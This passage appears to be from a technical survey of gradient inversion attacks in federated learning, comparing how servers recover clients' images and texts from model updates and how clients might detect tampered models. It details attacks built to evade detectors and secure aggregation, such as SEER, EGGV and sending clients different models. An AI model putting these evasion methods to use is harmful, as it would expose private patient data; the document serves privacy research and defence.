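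On batches of four short sentences, the attack scored 55.7 out of 100 for word overlap on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 with SLoRA, compared with 48.7 for the method of Petrov and colleagues. Under full fine-tuning, the attack scored 96.6 and their method scored 100. Low-rank updates therefore partly protect clients from a server that does not modify the model, but in this test the server still recovered about half the words.

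## How much leaks if the supplied weights are honest?

A passive server can sometimes reconstruct recognisable images from updates to an honest pre-trained model. Reconstruction works best when the client trains on a single image, and researchers disagree about how much the server can recover from batches of ordinary size.

Most of the studies measure success by *PSNR*, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and MSE is the average squared difference between the reconstruction and the original, then

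PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE)

in decibels (dB). A typical error of 10% of the brightness range gives 20 dB, and an error of 1% gives 40 dB. Scores near 10 mean little. A blank square of the right average brightness scores about 12 dB against a photograph whose pixels typically differ from that average by a quarter of the range.

### Why pre-trained weights are harder to invert

A passive server's search for a matching image works only if the gradient changes noticeably when the image changes, because the server uses those changes to decide which pixels to adjust. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this sensitivity is highest when the weights are random. Pre-trained weights already reflect other data, so the model responds less to a client's particular images.

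In *More Than Enough Is Too Much*, Wang, Hugh and Li (2024) add that gradients shrink as training brings the loss towards its minimum. This shrinkage matters less at the start of fine-tuning, when a new final layer still makes many mistakes.

Wang and colleagues also found that early attacks owed much of their success to unusual starting weights. The code for Deep Leakage from Gradients, the 2019 attack on which many later ones build, first redraws the network's weights at random between −0.5 and 0.5. PyTorch, a standard software library, would use a much narrower range, such as −0.1 to 0.1 for a neuron with 100 inputs. With the wide range, the attack could recover a single small photograph, but only from a lucky choice of starting noise. With PyTorch's range the result was very noisy, and with a pre-trained network it was hardly recognisable. (The paper's abstract says that a narrow range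 helps the attacker, but its experiments show the opposite.)

A second favourable assumption was about how gradients are computed in ResNets, a common family of image networks. ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using the current batch's averages during training and stored averages during evaluation. Clients compute gradients in training mode, but the code for some leading attacks computed them in evaluation mode. When Wang and colleagues corrected this, the attack they tested recovered almost nothing from untrained ResNets and slightly more from pre-trained ones, including a four-legged animal and a cup or jar from batches of eight images. So pre-training does not always hinder the attacker. On a vision transformer, reconstructions were very poor even for a single image.

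Fan and colleagues used a stronger attack to measure the effect of pre-training, with a ResNet and microscope slides of lung and colon tissue. With batches of 32, the score fell from 19.6 dB for random weights to 17.7 dB for pre-trained ones. With batches of 64, it fell from 18.3 to 16.1 dB. A drop of about 2 dB makes the squared error roughly one and a half times as large, which is little protection. The difference became negligible after several rounds of training.

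### How FedLeak improves the search

The stronger attack is called FedLeak. It leaves the model unaltered and uses no auxiliary data.

Fan and colleagues argue that earlier reconstructions were noisy because the searches had failed to converge. Researchers had often blamed the noise on the possibility that several images might produce the same gradient. In one test, the gradients of an older attack's reconstructions were 0.15 to 0.2 away from the true ones, whereas adding noise of 16 brightness levels out of 255 to the true images moved their gradients by less than 0.1. The reconstructions were therefore poor matches rather than alternative solutions. The server also has far more equations than unknowns. For a batch of 32 handwritten digits, a small ResNet provides 4.9 million gradient entries to determine 25,088 pixel values.

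This argument is limited because many of those entries may be redundant. The proof that the solution is unique applies only to fully connected networks, and it excludes cases where two different batches have the same average gradient.

To see why a search fails, let x be the true image, x′ the current guess and D the mismatch between their gradients. Each step subtracts η∇D from the guess, where η is the step size. Suppose that

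(x′ − x)·∇D > µ‖x′ − x‖²

‖∇D‖² < L‖x′ − x‖²

The guess then moves closer to the true image whenever the step size η is below 2µ/L. A large µ means the downhill direction points towards the true image, and a small L means the slope is gentle. Fan and colleagues examined an older attack in which 2µ/L was tiny and kept changing, so it was hard to find a step size that worked throughout.

FedLeak changes the search in two ways to widen this range. One is to match only the larger half of the gradient entries, because large entries tend to be most sensitive to the image. In a test on batches of 32 small photographs, this gave 21.3 dB, compared with 15.1 dB when all entries were matched.

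It also blends the slope at the current guess with the slope at a nearby point, which shortens steps that would overshoot. Suppose a search minimises x², starting at 0.5 with a step size of 1. The slope there is 1, so the search moves to −0.5, where the slope is −1, and then back to 0.5. If it instead weights the first slope by 0.7 and the second by 0.3, the blended slope is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the next guess is 0.1.

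Pre-training even helps the attacker slightly. Natural images activate relatively few neurons in a pre-trained model, so FedLeak penalises candidate images that activate many, which improved reconstruction quality by about half a decibel.

Fan and colleagues simulated 100 clients fine-tuning a 10-layer ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet. Each client took one training step before sending its update. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels.

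| Images | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 20.07 | 19.07 | 19.01 |
| Skin lesions | 23.35 | 22.47 | 22.16 |
| Lung and colon slides | 18.40 | 17.73 | 16.06 |

The slides most closely match the five hospitals' data. On these, the best rival attack scored at most 11.3 dB, even though it used a generative model trained on data similar to the clients'. FedLeak did worse on a vision transformer, scoring 15.6 dB for batches of 32 slides.

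Fan and colleagues also asked three volunteers to judge whether reconstructions showed the same content as the originals. In a harder test, with 12 local steps per update, the volunteers found a strong match for 20.4% of the slides, compared with 0.35% when the rival method was used.

### Sparse gradients and a disputed result

*Cracking Federated Privacy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason why starting weights matter. Some gradient entries are exactly zero, for instance because a ReLU neuron did not activate. The server learns little from such an entry, since every image that leaves the neuron inactive gives the same zero. Zhu and colleagues ran a standard attack on 20 face photographs, using a ResNet with four kinds of starting weights.

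| Starting weights | Share of gradient entries that are zero | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 20.3% | 18.91 |
| Random, orthogonal | 21.3% | 17.03 |
| Random, normal | 24.0% | 13.32 |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet | 34.4% | 11.16 |

The pre-trained model had the sparsest gradients and leaked the least. The correlation between sparsity and PSNR was −0.68 for the faces and −0.48 for small photographs. This does not prove that sparsity causes the reconstructions to fail, because the four sets of weights also differ in other ways.

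Their own attack handles sparse gradients better by working in two stages. The first compares only the directions of the gradients and gives extra weight to the entries where the client's gradient is not zero. If the client's gradient is (3, 0, 4) and the guess produces (3, 5, 4), the cosine similarity is 0.71 over all three entries but 1 over the two non-zero ones. The extra term keeps the search from moving away from a guess that already fits the non-zero entries, which carry the information. The second stage also compares the sizes of the entries, which brings out fine detail.

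With normally distributed random weights and a single image, the attack scored 47.7 dB on CIFAR-10, where the best earlier attack scored 25.5 dB. At 47.7 dB, a typical pixel is off by about one brightness level in 256. On larger images it scored 20 to 21 dB. These results show how well the attack works from a difficult random start, but clients who download a model do not start from random weights.

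Pre-trained weights were much harder to attack. When Zhu and colleagues started from ImageNet weights and attacked single face photographs at five points during training, the best attack averaged 14.4 dB. For batches of 16, they compared three attacks, including their own and FedLeak, on faces, CIFAR-10 and lung and colon slides. None scored above 13.4 dB with pre-trained weights.

FedLeak did far worse in Zhu and colleagues' tests than in Fan and colleagues' own. When Zhu and colleagues ran its published code unchanged, it recovered much more and beat their attack. That code computes gradients in training mode and replaces ReLU with the sigmoid, a smooth function that never becomes completely flat. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these differences may explain the gap.

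The sigmoid is the more worrying of the two. It would remove many of the exact zeros that hamper a search, and an ordinary pre-trained ResNet does not use it. If the published results came from the same code, they probably overstate how much a hospital would leak by fine-tuning a standard downloaded model.

### Honest weights with a prescribed architecture

The experiments above used full fine-tuning. Badiya and colleagues instead used LoRA, and tested passive attacks on a small vision transformer with honest ImageNet weights. With one CIFAR-10 image per update, three existing attacks scored between 12.8 and 15.8 dB. Many reconstructions contained the right patches in the wrong places.

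The gradient of a LoRA matrix is a sum over all the patches, so it says little about where each patch belongs. The model's position vectors would help, but they are frozen and have no gradients. Badiya and colleagues therefore had the server prescribe trainable position vectors in every layer. Let pₜ be the vector that a layer adds at position t, and zₜ the resulting embedding. A small change to pₜ changes zₜ by the same amount, so

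∂L/∂pₜ = ∂L/∂zₜ

The server now gets a separate gradient for each position. In a batch, however, this gradient is still an average over all the images.

The server applied GIAS to these gradients, an attack that relies on an *image prior*, a model of what realistic images look like. Here the prior is a generator that turns a short list of numbers into an image. The server first searches for the list whose image produces gradients closest to the client's, then adjusts the generator's weights to improve the match.

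| Images | GIAS alone (dB) | With trainable position vectors (dB) | Gain (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.77 | 25.91 | 10.14 |
| CelebA faces | 11.71 | 19.54 | 7.83 |
| Stanford Cars | 9.04 | 20.78 | 11.74 |

A gain of 10 dB cuts the squared error to a tenth. All three results are for a batch size of one, and they depend heavily on the generator. Of the two attacks that don't use a generator, the first gained 1.6 dB from the position vectors and the second lost 0.7 dB. The generator's training images must resemble the client's, but not closely. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 still helped recover images from the 100 different classes of CIFAR-100, at 24.2 dB. A server attacking the five hospitals would presumably need a generator trained on public slides.

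The advantage fades as batches grow. For CelebA faces at a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels, the scores were:

| Batch size | GIAS alone (dB) | With trainable position vectors (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.48 | 22.44 |
| 4 | 11.00 | 17.25 |
| 16 | 10.80 | 12.79 |
| 32 | 10.63 | 11.89 |

Other seemingly harmless choices mattered as much as the position vectors. The main CIFAR-10 results use LoRA matrices that both start with random values. The attack still reached 23.5 dB with the usual initialization, in which one matrix starts at zero, but only 10.3 dB with a third scheme called LoRA-One. It also reached 25.9 dB with a backbone pre-trained on ImageNet, compared with 17.7 dB for one pre-trained on CIFAR images. Two honest suppliers could therefore expose their clients to very different risks.

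### Is a prescribed architecture a form of corruption?

The server leaves the pre-trained weights unchanged, but the shared initialisation also includes the architecture, which the server chose so that the updates would leak more.

The accuracy gain that Badiya and colleagues cite in the server's defence is small, from 97.7% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.4% to 85.0% on Stanford Cars, where results varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points between runs. But other researchers have added position vectors to every layer purely for accuracy, so an honest designer could make the same choice, and a curious server could then exploit it.

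Calling the initialisation corrupted makes sense if someone chose the design to read client data. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would not reveal such a design. A client that notices the extra vectors should remove them rather than freeze them. On Stanford Cars, freezing them reduced accuracy to 81.5%, compared with 84.4% for the ordinary model without them.

A design also lasts longer than planted values such as PEFTLeak's, which training destroys. The position vectors continue to provide gradients in every round.

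### What corruption adds

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on batch size, having run the same attack with and without tampering. In the attack, called Fishing, a malicious server alters the final classification layer so that one class dominates the gradient. The attack worked very well on a pre-trained ResNet with a batch of 128 small photographs, recovering the only photograph that belonged to the chosen class. Without the altered layer, it failed completely. On a vision transformer, it failed even with the altered layer, so an attacker has to fit the tampering to the architecture.

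An attack on honest weights can recover a sharper picture than one that corrupts them. On CIFAR-10, Badiya and colleagues compared their attack, which uses honest weights, with PEFTLeak, which doesn't. For a single image, theirs scored 25.9 dB and PEFTLeak 16.3 dB. For batches of 32, theirs fell to 11.8 dB, while PEFTLeak scored 14.4 dB. Although the two attacks read different kinds of module, this suggests that a good generator can make up for the lack of corruption when the client trains on one image, but not on a large batch.

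For text, corrupting the weights can add less leakage. DAGER already recovers many texts almost perfectly from honest models under full fine-tuning, and the tampering in *MineGrad* matters most when the LoRA rank is low.

Corrupting the weights also lets an attacker be more certain that a recovered input is correct. An attacker who searches for an input cannot check the result against the original image, as researchers can. That check is unnecessary when a planted neuron has isolated the input, and Diana and colleagues' test can confirm the isolation.

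## Can a client detect a corrupted model before sending anything?

A client could find signs of many published attacks by running simple checks on its own computer. In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) argue that no attack can be both highly effective and well hidden, and conclude that malicious servers pose no serious threat to practical federated learning. Other researchers have designed attacks specifically to avoid detection. Nearly all the evidence concerns a server that alters the model partway through training, when the client still has an earlier version for comparison. A client that has just downloaded its first model has no earlier version to check it against.

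### Checks on the architecture and the weights

Attacks that add a layer are the easiest to stop. One version of binning, for instance, puts a fully connected layer in front of an ordinary image network. Clients normally agree on an architecture in advance, build the model themselves, and then load the weights the server sends. Wang and Li point out that standard software such as PyTorch compares those weights with the client's model during loading. If the server's file contains weights for a layer that the model lacks, the software either stops with an error or ignores the extra weights, so the attack fails even if the client never looks for it.

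This check helps only if the client got the architecture from a source it trusts. A hospital that downloads a model from a public library often takes the architecture from the same place as the weights, so the two will match. The check also accepts anything the server openly prescribes, such as Badiya and colleagues' trainable position vectors or Shi and colleagues' full-size adapter.

An attacker can also keep the architecture and change the weights so that the early layers copy the image through to a fully connected layer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for this in convolutional networks, which process images with small grids of weights called filters. A filter that copies its input has one large weight and zeros everywhere else. The test ignores signs and divides the largest weight in each filter by the sum of the others. The result is infinite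 for a copying filter, but it stayed below 0.3 in all 12 of the networks measured that had no copying layers.

Wang and Li suggest inspecting transformers' attention layers in a similar way. *Decepticons*, for example, sets some of these layers' weight matrices to zero and others to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

### When one example dominates the gradient

The Fishing attack alters the final layer so that one example supplies almost the whole gradient. To detect this, Garov and colleagues devised a measure called *D-SNR*, short for disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio. The client computes a separate gradient for each example in a batch. For each layer, it divides the size of the largest gradient by the combined size of the others, and it keeps the highest result:

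D-SNR = max over layers of [ maxᵢ ‖gᵢ‖ / (Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖ − maxᵢ ‖gᵢ‖) ]

Here gᵢ is the gradient of example i in that layer. If four gradients all have size 3, the ratio is 3/9, or about 0.33. If their sizes are 12, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 12/3, or 4, and one example's gradient would make up most of the average the client sends.

Garov and colleagues ran Fishing at several strengths on 100 batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images. The strongest version recovered an image from 77% of the batches, but did so undetected in only 4%. Weaker versions were harder to detect but recovered less, and none succeeded undetected in more than 8% of batches.

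D-SNR measures whether a batch is vulnerable, whatever the cause, so some honest models also score highly, particularly when they have overfitted their training data. Garov and colleagues consider such a warning useful, because an update from that model would expose one example.

D-SNR misses attacks that expose many examples at once. Wang and Li ran the attack from *Robbing the Fed* on a ResNet, with 128 bins. The tampering was obvious in a plot of the planted layer, where all the neurons had the same weights and nearly all the biases were in sorted order. But D-SNR barely changed and stayed close to zero, because no single example dominated the gradient. Wang and Li say the calculation may also have left out the planted layer.

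### Attacks designed to pass these checks

Garov and colleagues then built an attack, SEER, that their own measure would not catch. The server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, using auxiliary data. It first picks a property that usually singles out one image in a batch, such as being the brightest. It then trains the model and decoder to minimise

‖r(d(g\*)) − x\*‖² + α Σᵢ ‖d(gᵢ)‖²

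where x\* is the chosen image, g\* is its gradient, and the gᵢ are the gradients of the other images. The decoder has a filter d and a reconstructor r. The first term rewards an accurate copy of the chosen image, the second rewards a filter that reduces every other gradient to almost nothing, and α sets the balance between them.

The filter is linear, so applying it to a sum of gradients gives the same result as applying it to each gradient and adding the results. Suppose two images have gradients (3, 3) and (5, 1), and the filter subtracts the second number from the first. The gradients sum to (8, 4), and the filter turns this into 4. All of it comes from the second image, because the first contributes 3 − 3 = 0. The two gradients have similar sizes, about 4.2 and 5.1, so a client that does not know the filter sees nothing unusual.

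SEER recovered a recognisable image from 94% of batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images and from 82% of batches of 64 ImageNet photographs. In the comparison with Fishing, it succeeded on 90% of batches, and D-SNR flagged none of these. The auxiliary data did not have to match the client's closely. A model prepared on CIFAR-10 recovered an image from 98% of batches of skin-lesion photographs, after the experimenters shrank them to the size of CIFAR-10 images. However, the attack recovers at most one image from each batch.

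In *The Gradient Puppeteer* (2025), Xiang, Yang and colleagues describe EGGV, an attack that aims to recover the whole batch. They trained a model alongside a decoder that had to reconstruct images from a small random sample of gradient entries, 0.4% by default, which forces the model to spread information about every image throughout the gradient. The server then discards the decoder and runs an ordinary optimisation attack on the client's update. On batches of eight CIFAR-100 images, EGGV recovered all eight, with a lowest score of 20.4 dB, while SEER and Fishing recovered one image each.

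EGGV does not favour any image, so its D-SNR is close to that of a randomly initialised model. But Xiang and colleagues measured stealth only by D-SNR. They also examined 441 variations of their altered weights and found that the variations with the most leakage were often poor at classifying images. A client would expect poor accuracy from a random model, but not from one that a supplier describes as pre-trained.

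Xiang and colleagues found that SEER's D-SNR was clearly higher than that of honest models, but Garov and colleagues could not tell them apart. The results may differ because the two groups used different honest models for comparison. Xiang and colleagues used untrained models, while Garov and colleagues used snapshots from ordinary training, some of which may also have had high D-SNRs.

*Geminio* (2024) describes an attack in which the server specifies in words which images it wants, such as "human faces". A model that links images and text scores how well each auxiliary image fits the request. The server then trains the shared model so the loss is high on matching images and low on the rest. Matching images in the client's batch therefore dominate the gradient, and the server reconstructs them by optimisation. The attack works in any round, including the first, and the federation still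 ends up with a good model. A server can achieve this by returning to the honest weights after the attack, which a supplier cannot do.

### A trial run before training

Wang and Li propose that clients test each model they receive with a short warm-up. The client takes five training steps on 128 of its own examples, which took less than a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. After each step, it records the mean, the standard deviation and the largest absolute value of the weights and biases in the layers that attacks usually target. These include the first and last fully connected layers and, in a transformer, the first and last attention layers. For each measurement x, the client computes

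Z = (x − µ) / σ

where µ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the earlier values. If any Z is above a set threshold, the client sits out the round and sends nothing.

Wang and Li present this as a defence against every known attack of this kind, but their published results table covers only Fishing. In that test, the average bias in the attacked layer had a Z of nearly 100 billion, while an honest model's stayed below 4,000 throughout training. The difference is convincing, but D-SNR already catches Fishing easily. Wang and Li track the activations of batch normalisation layers to catch SEER, yet they report no test on it. They also give no false-alarm rate.

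The warm-up also can't test a frozen backbone, because it relies on detecting unusual changes in the weights, and frozen weights do not change. The client could still monitor the adapters and the final layer, but it would learn little about the backbone, which is the part the supplier is most likely to have corrupted.

### Statistical signs of tampering

*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough tests of detection so far. It covers four attacks whose designers had claimed some degree of stealth. SEER and Geminio learn their manipulations from data, while Scale-MIA and MKOR set the weights by hand without changing the architecture. Scale-MIA plants bins in the fully connected layers near the end of an image network and uses a decoder to turn the captured features into pictures. MKOR pairs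 neurons that have opposite weights, so that at most one neuron in each pair activates.

For attacks set by hand, the client computes four scores for every fully connected layer:

- *Neuron diversity* is the average distance between the weights of two neurons. It is zero if all the neurons are identical.
- *Weight entropy* measures how widely the weights spread over different values. It is low if the same few values keep recurring.
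- The *rank ratio* compares the number of independent rows in the weight matrix with the largest number possible. It falls if some neurons are multiples or combinations of others.
- The *bias check* looks for biases that are in perfect order or evenly spaced.

In the earlier binning example, two neurons each compute the mean of three numbers. Both have the weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so their diversity and entropy are zero and their rank ratio is one half. Ordinary training would almost never produce such a layer. The bias check is the weakest of the four, because an attacker can reorder the neurons without changing what the layer computes.

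A client can compute these scores without private data or an earlier model. Computing them took about 0.2 seconds for a ResNet and about two seconds for a smaller network with larger fully connected layers.

### Comparing a new model with the last one

SEER and Geminio leave no such patterns in the weights, so Carletti and colleagues look at how the model behaves. Each client keeps its own trained model from the last round it joined. When a new model arrives, the client runs all its data through both and compares the losses. It raises an alarm if at least two of these things happen:

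- the highest loss rises sharply;
- many examples have unusually high losses by the old model's standards;
- the loss at the 95th percentile rises sharply;
- the losses vary much more, relative to their average.

Geminio needs high losses on the images it targets, so it tends to set off this alarm.

The client also compares the sizes of the gradients for individual examples. SEER keeps these small and similar, which helps it pass the D-SNR test. But a client with an honest model for comparison can detect SEER because the gradients suddenly shrink.

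Carletti and colleagues simulated federations of 10 and 100 clients. The server behaved honestly except in a few rounds, when it sent an altered model to selected victims. In the main experiments, they ran 22 combinations of attack, dataset, network and federation size ten times each, and the detector caught every attack.

False alarms varied much more. The rate was below 1% in 19 of the 22 combinations, but 7.3% in one test of SEER and 24.3% and 33.9% in two tests of Scale-MIA, all with 10 clients. Less sensitive settings reduced the two highest rates to about 4% and still caught nearly every attack. Even at 4%, a client would needlessly abandon about eight rounds out of 200. That is a nuisance, but probably an acceptable one, for five hospitals that each hold a large share of the data.

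The tests also worked when only 30% of clients took part in each round, even though many clients then had an outdated model to compare against. The slowest part, the gradient comparison, took 10 to 19 seconds.

These results contradict Garov and colleagues' earlier argument that clients could not detect SEER by watching the loss, because individual clients' losses are too noisy. But they do not settle whether a hidden attack is possible, because Carletti and colleagues used the attackers' published code, which was written before this detector existed. A server that knew about the detector could train its model to keep losses and gradients close to those of the previous round. *Geminio* mentions that an advanced attacker could make its losses harder to spot. It is not yet known how much data such an attack could still recover.

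### Would SEER work in a realistic federation?

Wang and Li give two more reasons not to worry about attacks like SEER, even if a client does not check for them. One is that SEER depends on batch normalisation, which many modern networks do not use. Transformers, for example, generally use layer normalisation instead.

Batch normalisation makes each image's gradient depend on the other images in the batch. SEER can therefore pick out an image by its rank, such as the brightest, and every batch has one. Without batch normalisation, the server has to fix a brightness threshold in advance and hope that exactly one image exceeds it. The best threshold is one that each image exceeds with probability 1/B, where B is the batch size. The chance that exactly one image does so is then

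(1 − 1/B)^(B−1)

which is about 37% for a batch of 128. Wang and Li conclude that SEER is ineffective without batch normalisation, but their own formula supports a weaker claim. An attack that could expose a patient's image in up to a third of batches would still be serious.

No experiment resolves this. Garov and colleagues tested a version that relies less on ranking within the batch, and it recovered an image in 54–62% of batches, but all their experiments used a ResNet with batch normalisation. Wang and Li did not run SEER without batch normalisation either. This objection does not apply to Data traps, PEFTLeak and *MineGrad*, which target transformers with layer normalisation.

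The other reason is that local training overwrites the manipulation. A client trains the model only to classify images, so each step moves the weights away from the values the server chose. Wang and Li cite an experiment in which Garov and colleagues let eight clients continue training a SEER model. The original decoder still recovered an image from 94% of batches after two rounds and 89% after three, but from only 26% after four and 6% after five.

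This experiment measures how long the planted weights keep working when the client sends a fresh gradient each time. It doesn't show whether the decoder could recover images from an update that combines several local steps, as clients send in federated averaging. Garov and colleagues also suggest that the server could retrain its decoder each round to keep up with the model's changing weights. If a supplier had planted these weights in a shared initialisation, anyone with the decoder and the updates could have recovered images from most batches in the first three rounds.

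Training also does not erase every kind of manipulation. Feng and Tramèr's data traps preserve the data they capture through thousands of training steps, and a client cannot overwrite a frozen backbone. Wang and Li's argument is plausible for SEER, but it does not establish a general limit on corrupted models.

### The first model has no predecessor

A client can apply the static tests to the first model it receives because they need only the model's weights. To compare losses and gradients, the client needs an earlier model that it trusts. Carletti and colleagues excluded first-round attacks from their main experiments, but they suggest comparing the first model with a randomly initialised model or a standard public pre-trained one.

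The experiments with partial participation used random models as the baseline for clients whose first round was also an attack round, and the results for those clients are not reported separately. A random model could also be a misleading baseline for a pre-trained one, because an honest pre-trained model may well have smaller and more uniform gradients, which the detector would treat as a sign of SEER.

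A client can detect that the server has secretly replaced a well-known pre-trained model by comparing the first model it receives with the public copy. Carletti and colleagues consider first-round attacks less practical because the starting model is often one that everyone can check. But the comparison fails if a dishonest supplier corrupted the well-known model itself, since the server's copy would then match the public copy exactly.

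Comparing models with other clients would not help either, because a supplier gives everyone the same corrupted model. In the simulations, by contrast, only the victims received an altered model, so two clients could have exposed the server by comparing their copies.

The hospitals could instead compare the model with one of the same design from an unrelated publisher. They would attach the same new final layer to both and look for differences in losses, gradients and accuracy. This seems worthwhile, but the thresholds would need new tests because Carletti and colleagues set theirs for successive versions of one model. Two uncorrupted models trained by different organisations could differ far more.

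A client can check for some signs of corruption without a second model. A classifier with a new, random final layer should give each class roughly equal probability for nearly every image, so with C classes its loss should start near ln C. For the hospitals' two classes, that is about 0.69. A starting loss of 10 would be a sign of corruption, because it means the model gave the correct class a probability of less than 0.005% before it was trained on the task.

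### What the checks would probably find in attacks on fine-tuning

Neither Wang and Li nor Carletti and colleagues ran their detectors on data traps, PEFTLeak or *MineGrad*, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. The predictions in this table are inferences from how the attacks work.

| Check | Data traps | PEFTLeak | *MineGrad* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static tests | Probably miss them | Probably catch it | Probably catch it |
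| D-SNR | Probably catches them over several batches | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |
| Loss on the first model | A few extreme values | Unclear | Extreme for most classes |
| Accuracy on public data | Somewhat low | Very low | Very low |

PEFTLeak should be easy to detect if the client examines the adapters. All the neurons in an adapter that target the same position have identical weights, so their diversity is zero and their matrix has rank 1 out of a possible 64. The backbone should also look unusual because its layers pass embeddings on almost unchanged. If a layer does this with a 768 by 768 identity matrix, its entropy is about 0.01 bits, far below Carletti and colleagues' standard threshold of 3. A client could also run a few images through the backbone and check whether each block changes the embeddings. That test may be harder to evade, because the attack needs the embeddings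 to stay nearly the same however the attacker arranges the weights.

*MineGrad* leaves similar traces. One of its LoRA matrices contains only zeros and a few 1s, so it also has very low entropy. But a client would have to adapt the static tests, because an honest LoRA module starts with one matrix of all zeros, which would fail three of the four. A simpler warning sign is the model's enormous initial loss on every class except the favoured one.

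D-SNR would probably miss both attacks for the same reason it misses binning. The attacks extract information from many patches or tokens, and no single example has to dominate.

Data traps are harder to find in the weights. The model remains useful, and the traps occupy only a small part of it. If 64 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer were identical, they would account for only 0.04% of the neuron pairs in the diversity score, and the other neurons could still give the matrix full rank. A client would have to look for unusual individual neurons, especially ones with very large outgoing weights. It might also notice blocks of near-zero weights where Feng and Tramèr divide the embedding into separate parts.

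The traps' behaviour may be more revealing. An image that activates a trap gets an extreme prediction and produces a very large gradient. If there are 64 traps that respond independently, each to one image in a thousand, about 6% of images would activate at least one. About 27% of batches of 32 would contain exactly one such image, so a client that measured D-SNR on ten batches would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one such batch.

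A supplier could not easily remove this sign, because a trap needs a strong signal to close. The client could run the test on public images similar to its own. It could also safely measure losses and gradients on private images, as long as it did not update the weights. A warm-up like Wang and Li's on private images would store some of them in the traps, so the client would have to discard the trained copy.

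Dabholkar and colleagues' attack might be the hardest to detect, because honest developers also train backbones to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. The backbone would probably pass the static tests, and good accuracy on public images would make it look more trustworthy. A client might still detect the attack from the specially trained classification head.

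## Do aggregation, longer local training and added noise protect the client?

A client that doesn't notice a corrupted model can still limit what its updates reveal. Secure aggregation and longer local training make some attacks harder, but each has failed against an attacker who planned for it. Only DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise, guarantees a limit on leakage regardless of the weights the client starts from. That limit can be loose, and a corrupted model can make the updates leak most of what it allows.

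### What the server still sees under secure aggregation

In a common form of secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three hospitals have updates of 5, 2 and 4. The first two share the number 7, the first and third share 3, and the second and third share 6. The hospitals then send

5 + 7 + 3 = 15

2 − 7 + 6 = 1

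4 − 3 − 6 = −5

The total is 11, the same as 5 + 2 + 4, but no single message reveals a hospital's update. Real protocols draw the numbers from a huge range and handle clients that drop out.

Under secure aggregation, the server still learns the sum of the clients' updates. If five hospitals each take one training step on 32 images, that sum is equivalent to a gradient over 160 images, so secure aggregation protects them about as much as a larger batch would. PEFTLeak sorts the patches at each position into 320 slices. With 160 images, each patch has about a 61% chance of being alone in its slice, compared with 91% with 32 images. A server could still read many patches from the sum if all five hospitals started from the same corrupted backbone and adapters, though it would not know which hospital each patch came from.

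*MineGrad* would lose more, because each column of its LoRA gradient would hold an average of the tokens from all the clients.

Secure aggregation does not stop a supplier who reads data traps from the finished weights. It also fails if enough clients collude with the server. For example, four of the five hospitals could subtract their own updates from the sum to get the fifth hospital's update.

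### Sending clients different models

A malicious server can defeat secure aggregation without breaking the cryptography. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese described one method in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2022). The server sends the victim a working model and sends every other client a model that produces a zero gradient, so the sum of the updates equals the victim's update.

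LOKI, an attack that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, lets the server separate the clients' contributions even after they are added together. The server gives each client different filters, which steer that client's data into a separate part of the gradient. If one client sends (5, 2, 0, 0) and another sends (0, 0, 3, 1), the server can read both from the total, (5, 2, 3, 1).

Sami and colleagues combined the two ideas in *MineGrad*. They targeted two clients, using the LoRA matrices in blocks 1 to 4 for one and blocks 5 to 8 for the other. In any block where a client was not the target, the server set both of that client's LoRA matrices, A and B, to zero. Each matrix's gradient has the other matrix as a factor, so both gradients are zero and the client adds nothing to the sum for that block.

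With 25 to 100 clients in the federation, the server recovered every token of the two targets' 16-token texts and about 80% of the tokens in 32-token texts. The number of clients made no difference because the other clients contributed only zeros.

No published work tests PEFTLeak against secure aggregation, but the same trick should work. If the attacker set the tiny weights in the adapters' final layers to exactly zero for every client except the victim, the other clients would contribute nothing to the gradients the attack uses.

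A supplier acting alone cannot do any of this, because every client downloads the same files. Clients might also notice an all-zero LoRA module, since ordinary training cannot move it away from zero.

### Why several local steps disturb a closed-form attack

In federated averaging, the server receives only the total change in the weights after several steps, but repeating the steps does not by itself hide an input. If x is the only input that activates a neuron, and its loss derivatives over the steps are δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the neuron's weights change by −η(δ₁ + δ₂ + …)x and its bias by −η(δ₁ + δ₂ + …), so dividing the weight change by the bias change still gives x.

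Training moves the thresholds, which makes the attack harder. In the earlier binning example, two neurons both computed the mean of three numbers, with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6. The inputs were (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.7, 0.9), with loss derivatives of 0.5 and −0.2. After one step with a deliberately large step size of 1, neuron 1 no longer activates on either input, while neuron 2 activates on both.

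Suppose the client takes a second step on the same inputs, and the derivatives are now 0.4 and −0.1. The server receives the totals from both steps:

| | Summed weight gradient | Summed bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (0, 0.06, 0.12) | 0.3 | (0, 0.2, 0.4) |
| Neuron 2 | (−0.07, −0.05, −0.03) | 0.1 | (−0.7, −0.5, −0.3) |
| Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 | (0.07, 0.11, 0.15) | 0.2 | (0.35, 0.55, 0.75) |

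The subtraction gave an exact copy of the first input after one step, but after two it gave the average of both inputs. Smaller steps would move the thresholds less, so the damage depends on both the learning rate and the number of steps. New batches add a second problem, because later inputs can fall into a bin that an earlier input has already used.

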